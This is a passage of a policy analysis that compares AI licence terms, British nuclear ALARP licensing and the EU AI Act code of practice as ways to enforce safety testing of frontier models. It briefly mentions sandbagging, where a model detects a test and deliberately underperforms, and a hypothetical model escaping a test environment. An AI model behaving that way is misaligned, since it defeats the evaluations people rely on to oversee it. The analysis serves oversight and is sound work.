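In 2021 the companies had set up a joint review process, the Deployment Safety Board, that came much closer to an evaluation duty. According to a paper Microsoft wrote for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, a model that crossed an agreed capability threshold would go to the board before its first release or its use in a product. Staff prepared written records of how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate".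 The review also had to include a search for capabilities that nobody had yet noticed. Microsoft then ran a second review of its own on the finished product.

OpenAI wrote in its own paper for the summit that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", a stronger power than the review Microsoft described. The board had no say over whether to train a model. OpenAI named GPT-4 as the first such deployment. Neither company has disclosed whether the licence itself required the board's approval, or what would happen if one of them deployed a model without it.

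In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times (Roose, 2024) that some employees believed this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased, and that he had heard Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

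Microsoft at first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told Roose that the Indian tests had not used an OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. After the article appeared, Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a "small flight", a limited trial on live users, with results from an early version of GPT-4. He said that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but that approval came later. In the statement Roose printed, OpenAI's spokeswoman defended the company's safety record in general terms and did not address India.

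In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she did not consider the model a huge risk, but thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Her testimony supports the account Microsoft had already confirmed, but it is not a court's finding.

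A less well supported claim is that OpenAI advised against the Indian test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this to an April 2026 report in The New Yorker. If it is true, OpenAI knew that Microsoft was about to bypass the board and did not stop it.

A licence has to bind both the developer and the licensee to safety testing, because either may skip a test. Microsoft, the licensee, did so in its Bing trial in India. The licence also has to define release, because a company could argue that a small trial is not a release, even though the Bing trial involved real users. The board learned of the trial from complaints, and would have learned of it sooner if the licence had required notice before any live use. Later approval should not cure a breach, because a company that expects approval afterwards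 has little reason to wait.

Another witness at the Musk trial, David Schizer, addressed a separate allegation, that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely claimed that it needed none. Piedmont Exedra reports that Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance paid by Musk's side, was asked to assume that this was true and answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. If the model did prove safe, the company might owe no damages for the same conduct.

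### Who would sue

Under the rule of privity, outsiders cannot enforce a contract. US courts make an exception for people whom the parties meant to benefit, but commercial contracts often expressly rule this out. The Indian users of Bing would therefore have had great difficulty suing over the missed review, even if the licence required one. That leaves OpenAI and Microsoft to enforce the licence against each other.

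Microsoft and OpenAI both earn money when a model goes on sale. Microsoft took in $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11 per cent of its revenue, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Microsoft has not disclosed how much of this was revenue share and how much was payment for computing. It also owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI after the October 2025 deal. If Microsoft went to court to delay an OpenAI model, it would be suing a major customer that it partly owns, over a product that it sells. OpenAI was in an even weaker position to sue Microsoft in 2022, when it depended on Microsoft for computing power.

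Microsoft still has reason to care about safety, because a chatbot that misbehaves embarrasses the company whose name is on it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also sets out how the company assesses dangerous capabilities, but Microsoft wrote it under a voluntary commitment. And the risk of embarrassment gives Microsoft more reason to check for rude or false answers than for help with an attack on somebody else's network.

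The end of exclusivity probably weakened Microsoft's bargaining position further. While OpenAI relied on Microsoft to reach business customers, Microsoft could have seriously hurt OpenAI's business by refusing to take an untested model. OpenAI can now offer the model through other clouds, even if one strict licensee keeps it out of its own products.

The parties to a licence can agree to remove even a well-drafted safety term. On 27 February 2026 Microsoft (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their intellectual-property relationship "continues unchanged" and that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence. Two months later the companies ended the exclusivity. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses by then, which gave the companies an ordinary commercial reason for the change.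 No public evidence suggests that they were trying to escape a safety duty, but they could remove such a duty in the same way and would not necessarily have to announce it.

Requiring an outsider's consent to any change does not fully solve this, because the two parties can usually agree to delete that requirement too. The outsider needs rights of its own. The day before OpenAI announced the October 2025 deal, it signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that included safety undertakings. Microsoft cannot release OpenAI from these, because OpenAI made them to the state. One was a contract giving the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent an "effective approval right".

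A state can also sue under its own laws without being party to any licence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, seeking payment for alleged violations and a court order requiring it to test and develop its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). The allegations are unproven. No licensee is known to have asked a court for such an order.

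### What a customer can obtain

No frontier-model licence on the public record appears to contain a detailed evaluation covenant, a contractual promise that specifies which dangers the developer must test for, how thoroughly, and what happens if it does not. Confidential contracts may contain one. A business that buys AI services can ask for several narrower protections. *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, provides model terms for them. Bridge and colleagues wrote these terms for the Intellectual Property Owners Association as a customer's opening position, so a supplier may well refuse some of them.

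The toolkit covers audit rights, notice of security incidents and "version pinning", which keeps a customer on a fixed version of a model. Pinning matters for testing because a result applies only to the version tested, as AISI's two rounds with Mythos Preview showed. An attached service agreement sets targets for accuracy, hallucination rate (how often the model presents false statements as fact) and refusal rate. A schedule sets out the task types, test data and measurement method. If the supplier misses a target, the customer can receive service credits, which reduce its bill.

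The toolkit already provides most of what "appropriate safety guardrails" lacks: a test agreed in advance, a measured result, and a remedy that doesn't require the customer to prove its losses in court. But it uses these to check whether the service works for the buyer. None of its sections is devoted to testing for dangerous capabilities, and a discount would be a poor response if testing found one.

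Its definition of an AI security incident is similarly limited. The examples are mainly attacks on the service and data leaks, such as the theft of model weights or one customer's data reaching another. If a model broke out of a test environment and attacked a stranger's computers, the supplier could argue that it owed the customer no notice because the incident did not affect the service.

The refusal target could even reduce safety. Customers usually want fewer refusals because each one interrupts their work. If the agreed test data contain only legitimate requests, a supplier can meet the target by loosening its filters, and the score will not measure whether the model has also become more likely to help with an attack.

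## How British nuclear site licences handle "reasonably practicable"

A British nuclear site licence is a government permission, so the operator is not free to rewrite it, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI can rewrite their licence whenever both want to. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor, or certain other nuclear plant, without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and ONR decides which conditions to attach. The main safety duty behind those conditions is an efforts standard, which requires the operator to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". British law has applied those words to all employers since 1974, and the main complaint about the standard in the nuclear industry is now that it is too demanding.

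ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence, covering a site from design to decommissioning. Most require the operator to devise and carry out "adequate arrangements" for some part of its work, such as controlling operations or supervising staff, according to HSE's *Nuclear site licence conditions*. HSE, the Health and Safety Executive, licensed nuclear sites before ONR existed. Such conditions are management-based rules in Coglianese's scheme, but here a regulator judges whether the arrangements are good enough.

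### The safety case

Condition 23 requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, a written argument with evidence that the plant is safe enough to run. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, describes how a safety case links claims to evidence through arguments. An operator might claim, for instance, that its reactor will shut down safely if the site loses power. It would argue that two independent systems can each shut the reactor down, then produce the test records for both. The safety case also sets the limits within which staff run the plant, and it should describe its own weak points. Where the operator is unsure how a material or system will behave, ONR expects a wider safety margin.

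A missing test therefore counts against the operator. If a nuclear operator has not tested a shutdown system, its own safety argument has a gap, and ONR can withhold permission without proving what a sensible operator would have done. In the Cephalon case, by contrast, the sellers had to prove that Teva's omissions were commercially unreasonable, and they failed to do so.

A model licence could likewise require the developer to show before release that its model cannot take over a defended network, or that its safeguards would stop anyone using it to do so. Weak elicitation can help a developer under a simple ban on dangerous models, but under this duty it would leave the developer's claim unsupported, provided the regulator is expert enough to notice.

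### From a coal mine to gross disproportion

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to protect its workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and inspectors usually speak of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats the two phrases as the same test.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". To escape liability, the owner had to show a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner also had to make this comparison before the accident,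 according to the extract in *ALARP*, a guidance note from Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA. The company that controls the hazard therefore bears the burden of proof, and it cannot meet that burden with a calculation first made for the trial.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* sets out the stages in which inspectors apply the test. They start with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that normally reduce a risk far enough in similar circumstances. For a familiar hazard, an operator that adopts these controls properly usually has little more to prove. For a novel or very high risk, the operator must also identify what else it could do to reduce the risk and explain why it should not do it. It considers the options from the safest downwards, and can reject one only if the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

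ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure, and it holds every operator to the same standard whatever its size. The Cephalon contract measured the buyer against companies with similar resources. A small AI developer could excuse a small testing budget under a clause like Cephalon's, but not under ONR's approach.

The operator can, however, count lost profit as part of the sacrifice, for example when it has to shut a power station to fit new equipment. If the shutdown only postpones production, HSE lets the operator count little more than the interest on the delayed income. An AI developer that had to delay a release for testing would presumably argue that it had permanently lost customers to a rival, and a regulator would find that hard to check.

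### A worked example

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives a worked example for a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a major explosion. HSE multiplies the number of people harmed by a money value for each injury, by the annual probability of an explosion, and by 25. The money values date from 2003.

| Harm avoided | People | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
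|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |

Removing the risk altogether is therefore worth £9,283. The law lets the company refuse a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, not merely greater, so HSE multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor before comparing it with the cost.

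No statute fixes the factor. ONR cites figures that John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor: up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public, about two when the risk is low and about ten when it is higher. At a factor of two, the chemical company would have to spend up to about £18,600. HSE uses ten in its example because the explosion would harm so many people, which raises the limit to about £93,000. A £50,000 barrier that removed the risk would therefore be compulsory at a factor of ten but grossly disproportionate at a factor of two.

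A greater risk raises the limit in two ways. Suppose an inspector first applied a factor of two to a plant, then found that an explosion was ten times as likely as previously thought. The expected benefit would rise tenfold. If the inspector also raised the factor to ten, the company's spending limit would rise fiftyfold, from £18,600 to about £930,000.

HSE also allows for bad estimates, because the inputs to such a calculation can easily be wrong by a factor of three. A £200,000 measure costs just over twice the £93,000 limit, so HSE would not find a company's refusal to adopt it compelling unless the company had already used pessimistic figures. Neither regulator lets a company rely on arithmetic alone. ONR calls the judgement primarily qualitative, and an operator cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless its alternative works at least as well.

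### Good practice and common practice

Relevant good practice overlaps with peer benchmarking, since what other companies do is one source of it. But ONR ranks the sources by the weight a court would probably give them. Codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved come first, followed by regulators' published guidance, other written standards (including those of industry bodies), and finally unwritten industry practices.

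If every operator halved its inspections, that would not count as good practice unless ONR accepted that the remaining inspections reduced the risk enough. Likewise, if leading AI developers all shortened outside testers' access to their models, a licence clause tied to regulator-endorsed practice would still require the longer access until the regulator changed its guidance.

The "good" in "relevant good practice" means good enough to satisfy the law, and ONR says inspectors should not normally demand best practice. The standard is therefore less demanding than a duty to use the state of the art, such as the European one for AI. Relevant good practice has no legal force of its own, and an operator can choose another method if it gets an equivalent result. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that ONR restated this in a new policy.

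The government wants operators to lead in identifying good practice, including from other hazardous industries, though inspectors would still judge the result. I expect the same change in AI would bring the standard much closer to judging developers against their peers, because developers write down most of the practice themselves.

### Old plants and new standards

Condition 15 requires the operator to review the plant's whole safety case periodically, usually about every ten years. ONR expects the operator to compare an old plant with modern good practice, including standards that did not exist when the plant was built. The operator must look for partial improvements but does not always have to rebuild. It can argue that an upgrade is not worthwhile because the plant will soon close, but ONR may accept this only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years.

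The licence keeps the same wording for decades while knowledge and guidance change, and periodic review requires the operator to take account of those changes. Under a similar duty, an AI developer would have to explain at its next review why a saturated test, such as Cybench, still provided any useful evidence.

Ten years between reviews would be far too long for AI, given how quickly AISI has seen cyber capability grow. ONR also expects operators to update the safety case between reviews, after a modification, an incident or a relevant research finding. Equivalent triggers for a model would matter more than any fixed interval, and might include a new saved version, an attack it makes during testing without being asked, or a better elicitation method.

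### What ONR can do to an operator

The conditions give ONR several powers to intervene before an accident (ONR, *Licence condition handbook*, 2017). Where a condition requires ONR's consent, the operator must get it before taking a step such as restarting a reactor after a maintenance shutdown. Once ONR approves an arrangement, the operator may not change it without ONR's permission. ONR can also issue a direction ordering the operator to act, for example by shutting down a process. Under the 1974 Act, inspectors can also issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for correcting a breach, or a prohibition notice, which stops a dangerous activity.

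Breaching a licence condition is a criminal offence, as is breaching the general duty in the 1974 Act. Prosecutors do not have to wait for an injury. In defining risk, ONR cites *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), a non-nuclear case under the same general duty. Inspectors had found poor control of the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in the cooling system of the museum's London building. The trustees argued that nobody had proved the bacteria had endangered any member of the public. The Court of Appeal upheld their conviction because exposing people to a possible danger was enough to breach the duty.

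If AI law had an equivalent offence, a regulator could prosecute a developer for skipping a test even if the model did no harm, a case in which a licensee would struggle to claim damages. A power to require the regulator's consent would probably be more useful, because it works before release and does not depend on a court.

### The complaint that nobody knows what it means

Critics have good grounds for calling the standard vague. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, published by HSE, acknowledges that HSE's guidelines require disproportion to be "gross" without defining the word, and suggests looking at what others did in comparable circumstances. Some lawyers doubt that the word belongs in the test. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* reports that one judgment in *Baker v Quantum*, a Supreme Court case about workplace noise, called gross disproportion "an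 unjustified gloss" on the statute.

The fullest criticism is in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the prime minister commissioned from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton. The taskforce found that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", so that operators must keep lowering risks for negligible benefit. One example is ONR's benchmark for the radiation dose to a member of the public from a site in normal operation. ONR starts with a one-in-a-million annual risk of death and assumes that each sievert of radiation adds a 5 per cent risk. That gives 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of what the average person in Britain receives from all sources.

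Inspectors were supposed to stop asking for more once an operator met the benchmark, but the taskforce found that operators and regulators treated it as a target. It also found that ONR's predecessor had lowered its dose benchmarks in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had barely changed. This too was drift, but it made the duty stricter because the regulator came to expect what operators had already achieved.

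Uncertainty about what the regulator would accept caused problems of its own. One operator told the taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked it. Safety cases have also grown so long and technical that the taskforce thought they might be defeating their purpose.

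Defenders reply that compliance decisions rarely depend on the vague words alone. According to the UK government's *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, operators in most cases meet the duty by applying established good practice and showing that they have. The taskforce itself thought the framework could be "highly effective" if people applied it properly. It considered a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that the regulator could override for strong reasons. ONR's draft principles now call the lower benchmarks "regulatory focus levels" and state that they are not targets.

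In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, with a consultation by the summer and final changes before the end of 2026. The wider programme is running late. By the end of September, there had been significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, according to a Centre for British Progress assessment reported by Wangmo.

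In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed deleting its own version of the standard, "as low as reasonably achievable", from its radiation rules. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) reports that the commission said the phrase had led to inconsistent practice and subjective enforcement. The commission would rely on its existing dose limits instead, but an AI regulator that dropped a vague standard of effort would have no comparable limit to rely on.

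The British evidence mostly shows vague wording making nuclear operators too cautious, but the same wording may not make AI companies cautious. The taskforce found that nuclear operators often lack strong financial incentives and prefer to avoid arguments with the regulator. Frontier developers are competing with each other, and a week's delay can matter a great deal to them. They would probably contest an unclear duty much more often, and its vagueness could let them do too little.

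ONR currently believes it has no lawful power to consider national needs such as "keeping the lights on" in its decisions. As part of its reforms, the government also intends to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security. An AI regulator should be wary of copying this change, because developers would argue in nearly every case that a strict test helps a foreign rival.

### Where AI lacks the numbers

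Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk by breaking an accident into steps. For example, they combine the chance that a pump fails with the chance that its backup also fails, based on records of how such equipment behaves. The estimates are imperfect, but ONR can compare them with published levels. Under its draft principles, any individual's risk of death from accidents is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, and inspectors should not seek further improvements when it is below 1 in a million. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, the corresponding levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

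Frontier AI has few agreed failure rates to put into such a calculation. For example, AISI's tests of Mythos Preview did not show how often people would use the model to attack real companies, or how often those attacks would succeed.

The disproportion test gives little guidance when the probability is this uncertain. Suppose a misused model could cause £1 billion of damage, and experts put the chance somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected damage is between £1,000 and £1 million a year. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to spend up to £10,000 a year under the low estimate and up to £10 million under the high one. A safeguard costing £200,000 a year would be far too expensive under the low estimate and obviously required under the high one. HSE allows for errors of a factor of three, which does not help much when the estimates differ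 by a factor of a thousand.

The value of a safety evaluation is even harder to calculate, because an evaluation reduces risk only if the developer acts on the result. A licence should therefore probably require evaluations as evidence in the developer's safety case, and apply the disproportion test only to safeguards.

ONR's draft principles also suggest a way to proceed without a reliable probability. Where the hazard (the harm that could occur) is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, inspectors may concentrate on the hazard and expect a more rigorous demonstration of safety. Capability evaluations already measure something close to hazard. A regulator could require stronger safeguards and more testing once a model can take over a defended network, without first establishing how many people would misuse it. But the developer and the regulator would still disagree about how much more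 testing was enough. Relevant good practice would help them less than it helps a nuclear inspector, because AI has little of the formally approved guidance that ranks highest on ONR's list.

Frontier models also change in ways that reactors do not. ONR lets a company building a series of reactors use one finished plant as a template for the next, generally without reopening arguments it has already justified, as long as the overall risk is low and the company learns from experience. A developer might want the same treatment for an updated model, but the newer saved version of Mythos Preview did much better in AISI's simulations than the earlier one, so a safety case for the earlier version would have needed new tests before it could support the newer one.

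## The European code of practice and its "state of the art" duty

An AI developer needs no permission to sell a model in the European Union, whereas a British nuclear operator cannot run a reactor until ONR has licensed the site. Instead, the EU's AI Act imposes duties that the developer must meet by the time the model goes on sale, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can act against it if it does not. A code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties and contains the most detailed evaluation requirements now attached to selling a frontier model.

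Article 55 of the Act sets out the duties (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyber-attack.

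The code's Safety and Security chapter expands this into ten commitments and four appendices. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the whole text, which Zacherl helped to draft as one of the chapter's vice-chairs. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

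Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

ONR can withhold its consent if an operator's safety case has a gap, and the operator has to wait. A developer in the EU, however, can start selling a model once it has filed a report with the Commission, without waiting for an answer. Since the Commission never gave permission, it has none to revoke and needs grounds under the Act to stop the model. Its powers do, however, cover models that are already on sale.

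### What "state of the art" means

The code distinguishes the state of the art from best practice, which is what the developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". This is a higher standard than ONR normally demands of nuclear operators.

The "state of the art" standard also differs from peer benchmarking. If the leading developers all cut outside testers' access from six weeks to one, best practice might weaken, but the state of the art should not, because it includes the work of universities and public bodies such as AISI, which have no product to launch.

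Under the chapter's introductory paragraphs, developers will "often" need state-of-the-art methods or better, but they may use a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. This exception is sensible where an easy test is enough. An old benchmark that is useless for comparing strong models can still clear a weak one. For example, a model that fails nearly every Cybench challenge after thorough elicitation is very unlikely to take over a corporate network, and building a defended network to confirm this would waste money.

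"Conclusively" is a strict standard, and a low score on a low-effort test does not meet it. But the developer is the first to judge whether its own test was conclusive, and saves money by deciding that it was.

It is uncertain whether the exception applies to evaluations. The measure on evaluations requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and has no exception of its own. A developer would argue that the introductory paragraph qualifies everything after it. The Commission could reply that a general remark about appropriate measures does not weaken a specific requirement. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under Article 55, so no court has reviewed such a fine.

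Article 55's requirement that protocols be both standardised and state of the art also creates a tension, because a method usually has to exist for some time before anyone standardises it. European standards bodies may eventually publish a harmonised standard for these models, and developers that follow it will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If that standard named particular tests, it could bring back the problem of the 2024 licence that requires only Cybench.

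The code also requires scrutiny to be proportionate to the systemic risk, so a more dangerous model needs more of it. The code avoids the ambiguity in Johnson & Johnson's list of factors because it does not include expected profit as something to weigh against testing.

### From first tests to the report

While developing a model, a signatory runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a given amount of training compute. It must complete a full assessment before it first puts the model on the EU market. In that assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one with model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

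The developer must repeat this assessment when it has reason to think that its earlier conclusion no longer holds. A serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable can be such a reason. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. This requirement would cover a case like the newer saved version of Mythos Preview.

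Signatories must also reassess their safety arguments when evaluation methods materially improve, which a licence with a fixed list of tests would not require. A signatory whose argument rested on Cybench would have to reassess it once better cyber tests appeared, even if its own model had not changed. Signatories must also send the Commission an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. ONR's equivalent review takes place about every ten years.

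The elicitation requirement is one of the best parts of the code because it sets an external standard for how much elicitation is enough. The developer must at least match what the relevant misusers could do, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. If the risk scenario is a criminal group that could use 100 million tokens on an attack, a test capped at 2.5 million tokens falls short, whatever other developers do. The developer must also minimise the chance of sandbagging, in which a model detects a test and deliberately underperforms.

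Testers must do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. Their results must be reproducible, and they can help show that a result holds outside the laboratory by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. For The Last Ones, they would record that the network had no defenders.

Testers need both technical skill and knowledge of the particular danger. The code offers three indications of this: a PhD or equivalent work, a recognised evaluation method of the tester's own design, or three years in the field. Testers also need enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. This comes close to the fixed minimum that Gibson Dunn suggested for earnouts, but it is only an example, so a developer that took ten days could still argue that ten were enough. The code requires only that computing power, staff and engineering support be "adequate".

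The team must have adequate access to the model, which will often mean the version with the fewest safeguards. A model that refuses every request to attack a network may still be able to attack one, and somebody may later find a way round the refusal. Where appropriate, testers also see the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

A signatory must have qualified outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model for each systemic risk. These evaluators must be independent of the developer in their finances, operations and management. The code does not specify how large a fee creates financial dependence. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer presumably fails the condition, but many less extreme cases are unclear.

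A developer can forgo external testing in two cases. The first is the comparison with an earlier model. The second is when the developer has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It may then proceed if it allows for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. A developer could exploit this second exemption by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept. However, it would have to justify the lack of external testing in its report, so the Commission would at least learn that nobody from outside had tested the model.

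After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for publishing their findings, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

All of this goes into a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes the results of every relevant evaluation and a description of how the testers elicited the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can check what the model was doing. The developer must also argue that the remaining risks are acceptable and list the conditions under which that argument would fail.

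This is very close in form to a British safety case. But the developer sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk, and the model can go on sale without the AI Office agreeing to them. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report has to give the reasons for going ahead but can leave out the detailed evaluation results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before any official saw how it performed in its tests.

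The public sees less. A signatory publishes a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Relying on an earlier model

The code lets a developer skip external testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, because testing is expensive and repeating it for every small revision would be wasteful. The comparison applies separately to each risk, so a model might qualify for the exemption for biological weapons but not for cyber-attacks.

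The developer first needs a safe reference model. A model qualifies if it was on the market before the code appeared, or if it has been through the full assessment with acceptable results and the AI Office has its Model Report. The first route allows models from early 2025 that may never have had an outside test, but this probably does little harm, because a frontier model released today would outscore them.

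The developer must also know enough about the reference model, including its architecture, abilities, behaviour and safeguards. The developer's own models are assumed to meet this condition. Another company's model is assumed to meet it only if the developer has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (its learned numbers). Published benchmark scores for a rival's closed model would not be enough. There must also be no other reasonable ground to think that the reference model is unsafe.

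The developer then compares the new model with the reference model. It must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference, within a "negligible margin of error", on short, state-of-the-art benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as in the safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

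If the new model passes, the developer does not have to use outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also stop the six-monthly updates. It still has to carry out its own evaluations, report serious incidents and file a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

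Suppose a developer measures cyber ability with a 32-step simulated attack, the same length as The Last Ones. Outside evaluators test the developer's first release, which completes 16 steps on average. Each later release completes one more step than the one before, and each time the developer calls this a minor increase and skips the outside test.

| Release | Average steps completed | Increase over the previous release | Increase since the last outside test |
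|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 22 | 1 | 6 |

The same gap separated Claude Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, yet the developer in the example has crossed it with no outside test after the first. No individual comparison looks unreasonable, so it is hard to say at which release the AI Office should have objected.

The code allows this if release 2 can serve as the reference for release 3, but a reference model must have completed the full assessment. The developer would say that release 2 completed it, using an exemption that the code provides. But the code describes the skipped work as "exempted" parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a model without an outside test has not completed it. Every later release would then be compared with release 1, and the accumulated increase would soon stop being minor. This second reading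 fits the purpose of the chapter better, and the chapter itself calls for interpretation by purpose. The AI Office could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

Measurement error makes the problem worse. Suppose two equally capable models each pass about half the tasks on a 100-task, pass-or-fail benchmark. If the results are independent, chance will produce a gap of up to 14 percentage points in 95 per cent of comparisons. A developer could therefore report that a model scoring ten points higher showed no statistically significant improvement. Reducing that 14-point range to two points would require about 4,800 tasks. The code requires a wide safety margin for measurement errors, so a noisy benchmark ought to make the exemption harder to claim.

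The comparison fails if the benchmark is saturated, because a successor cannot score higher than a reference model that already gets full marks, however dangerous the successor is. The requirement to use state-of-the-art benchmarks prevents this, provided somebody checks that the benchmarks meet it.

A reference model can later lose its status, for example because an incident shows it was less safe than the developer thought. The developer then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime, unless the incident also shows that its own risks are unacceptable.

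### Developers that did not sign

A developer that does not join the code is still subject to Article 55 and the same fines. Until a harmonised standard exists, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The burden of proof is on the developer, as it is on a British employer who claims that a precaution was not reasonably practicable. Releasing the model under an open licence does not remove the duty, as Arab48 notes.

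Developers that don't sign the code keep some freedom, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, 20 business days or random samples, all of which come from the code. A non-signatory could argue that a strong internal team meets the state of the art without any outsiders. Its position would be weak, though, because the Commission would naturally compare its methods with what the signatories have promised. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters "another way", which treats the code as the standard for signatories and non-signatories alike.

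A company that signs the code can still be fined. The code's statement of objectives says that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Conversely, a signatory that broke a commitment in the code could try to show that its actions still satisfied Article 55.

### Who decides where the forefront is

The best argument for the European standard is that it keeps up with new testing methods without being amended. When a better method appears, it becomes part of the duty, and a developer that ignores it is in breach. No legislature could rewrite a fixed list of tests as fast as models are outgrowing cyber tests. The standard also cannot fall to the level of the least careful developer, at least as long as someone outside the industry is doing good research.

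However, most of the people who know what the state of the art is work for the developers, a point Schuett and colleagues made about elicitation. A company that finds a better technique and keeps it secret has advanced the state of the art, but the AI Office cannot hold anyone to a method it doesn't know about. The developer also writes the risk scenarios, chooses the benchmarks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its new model resembles an old one. Each choice can be challenged, but together they come close to letting the developer define its own duty.

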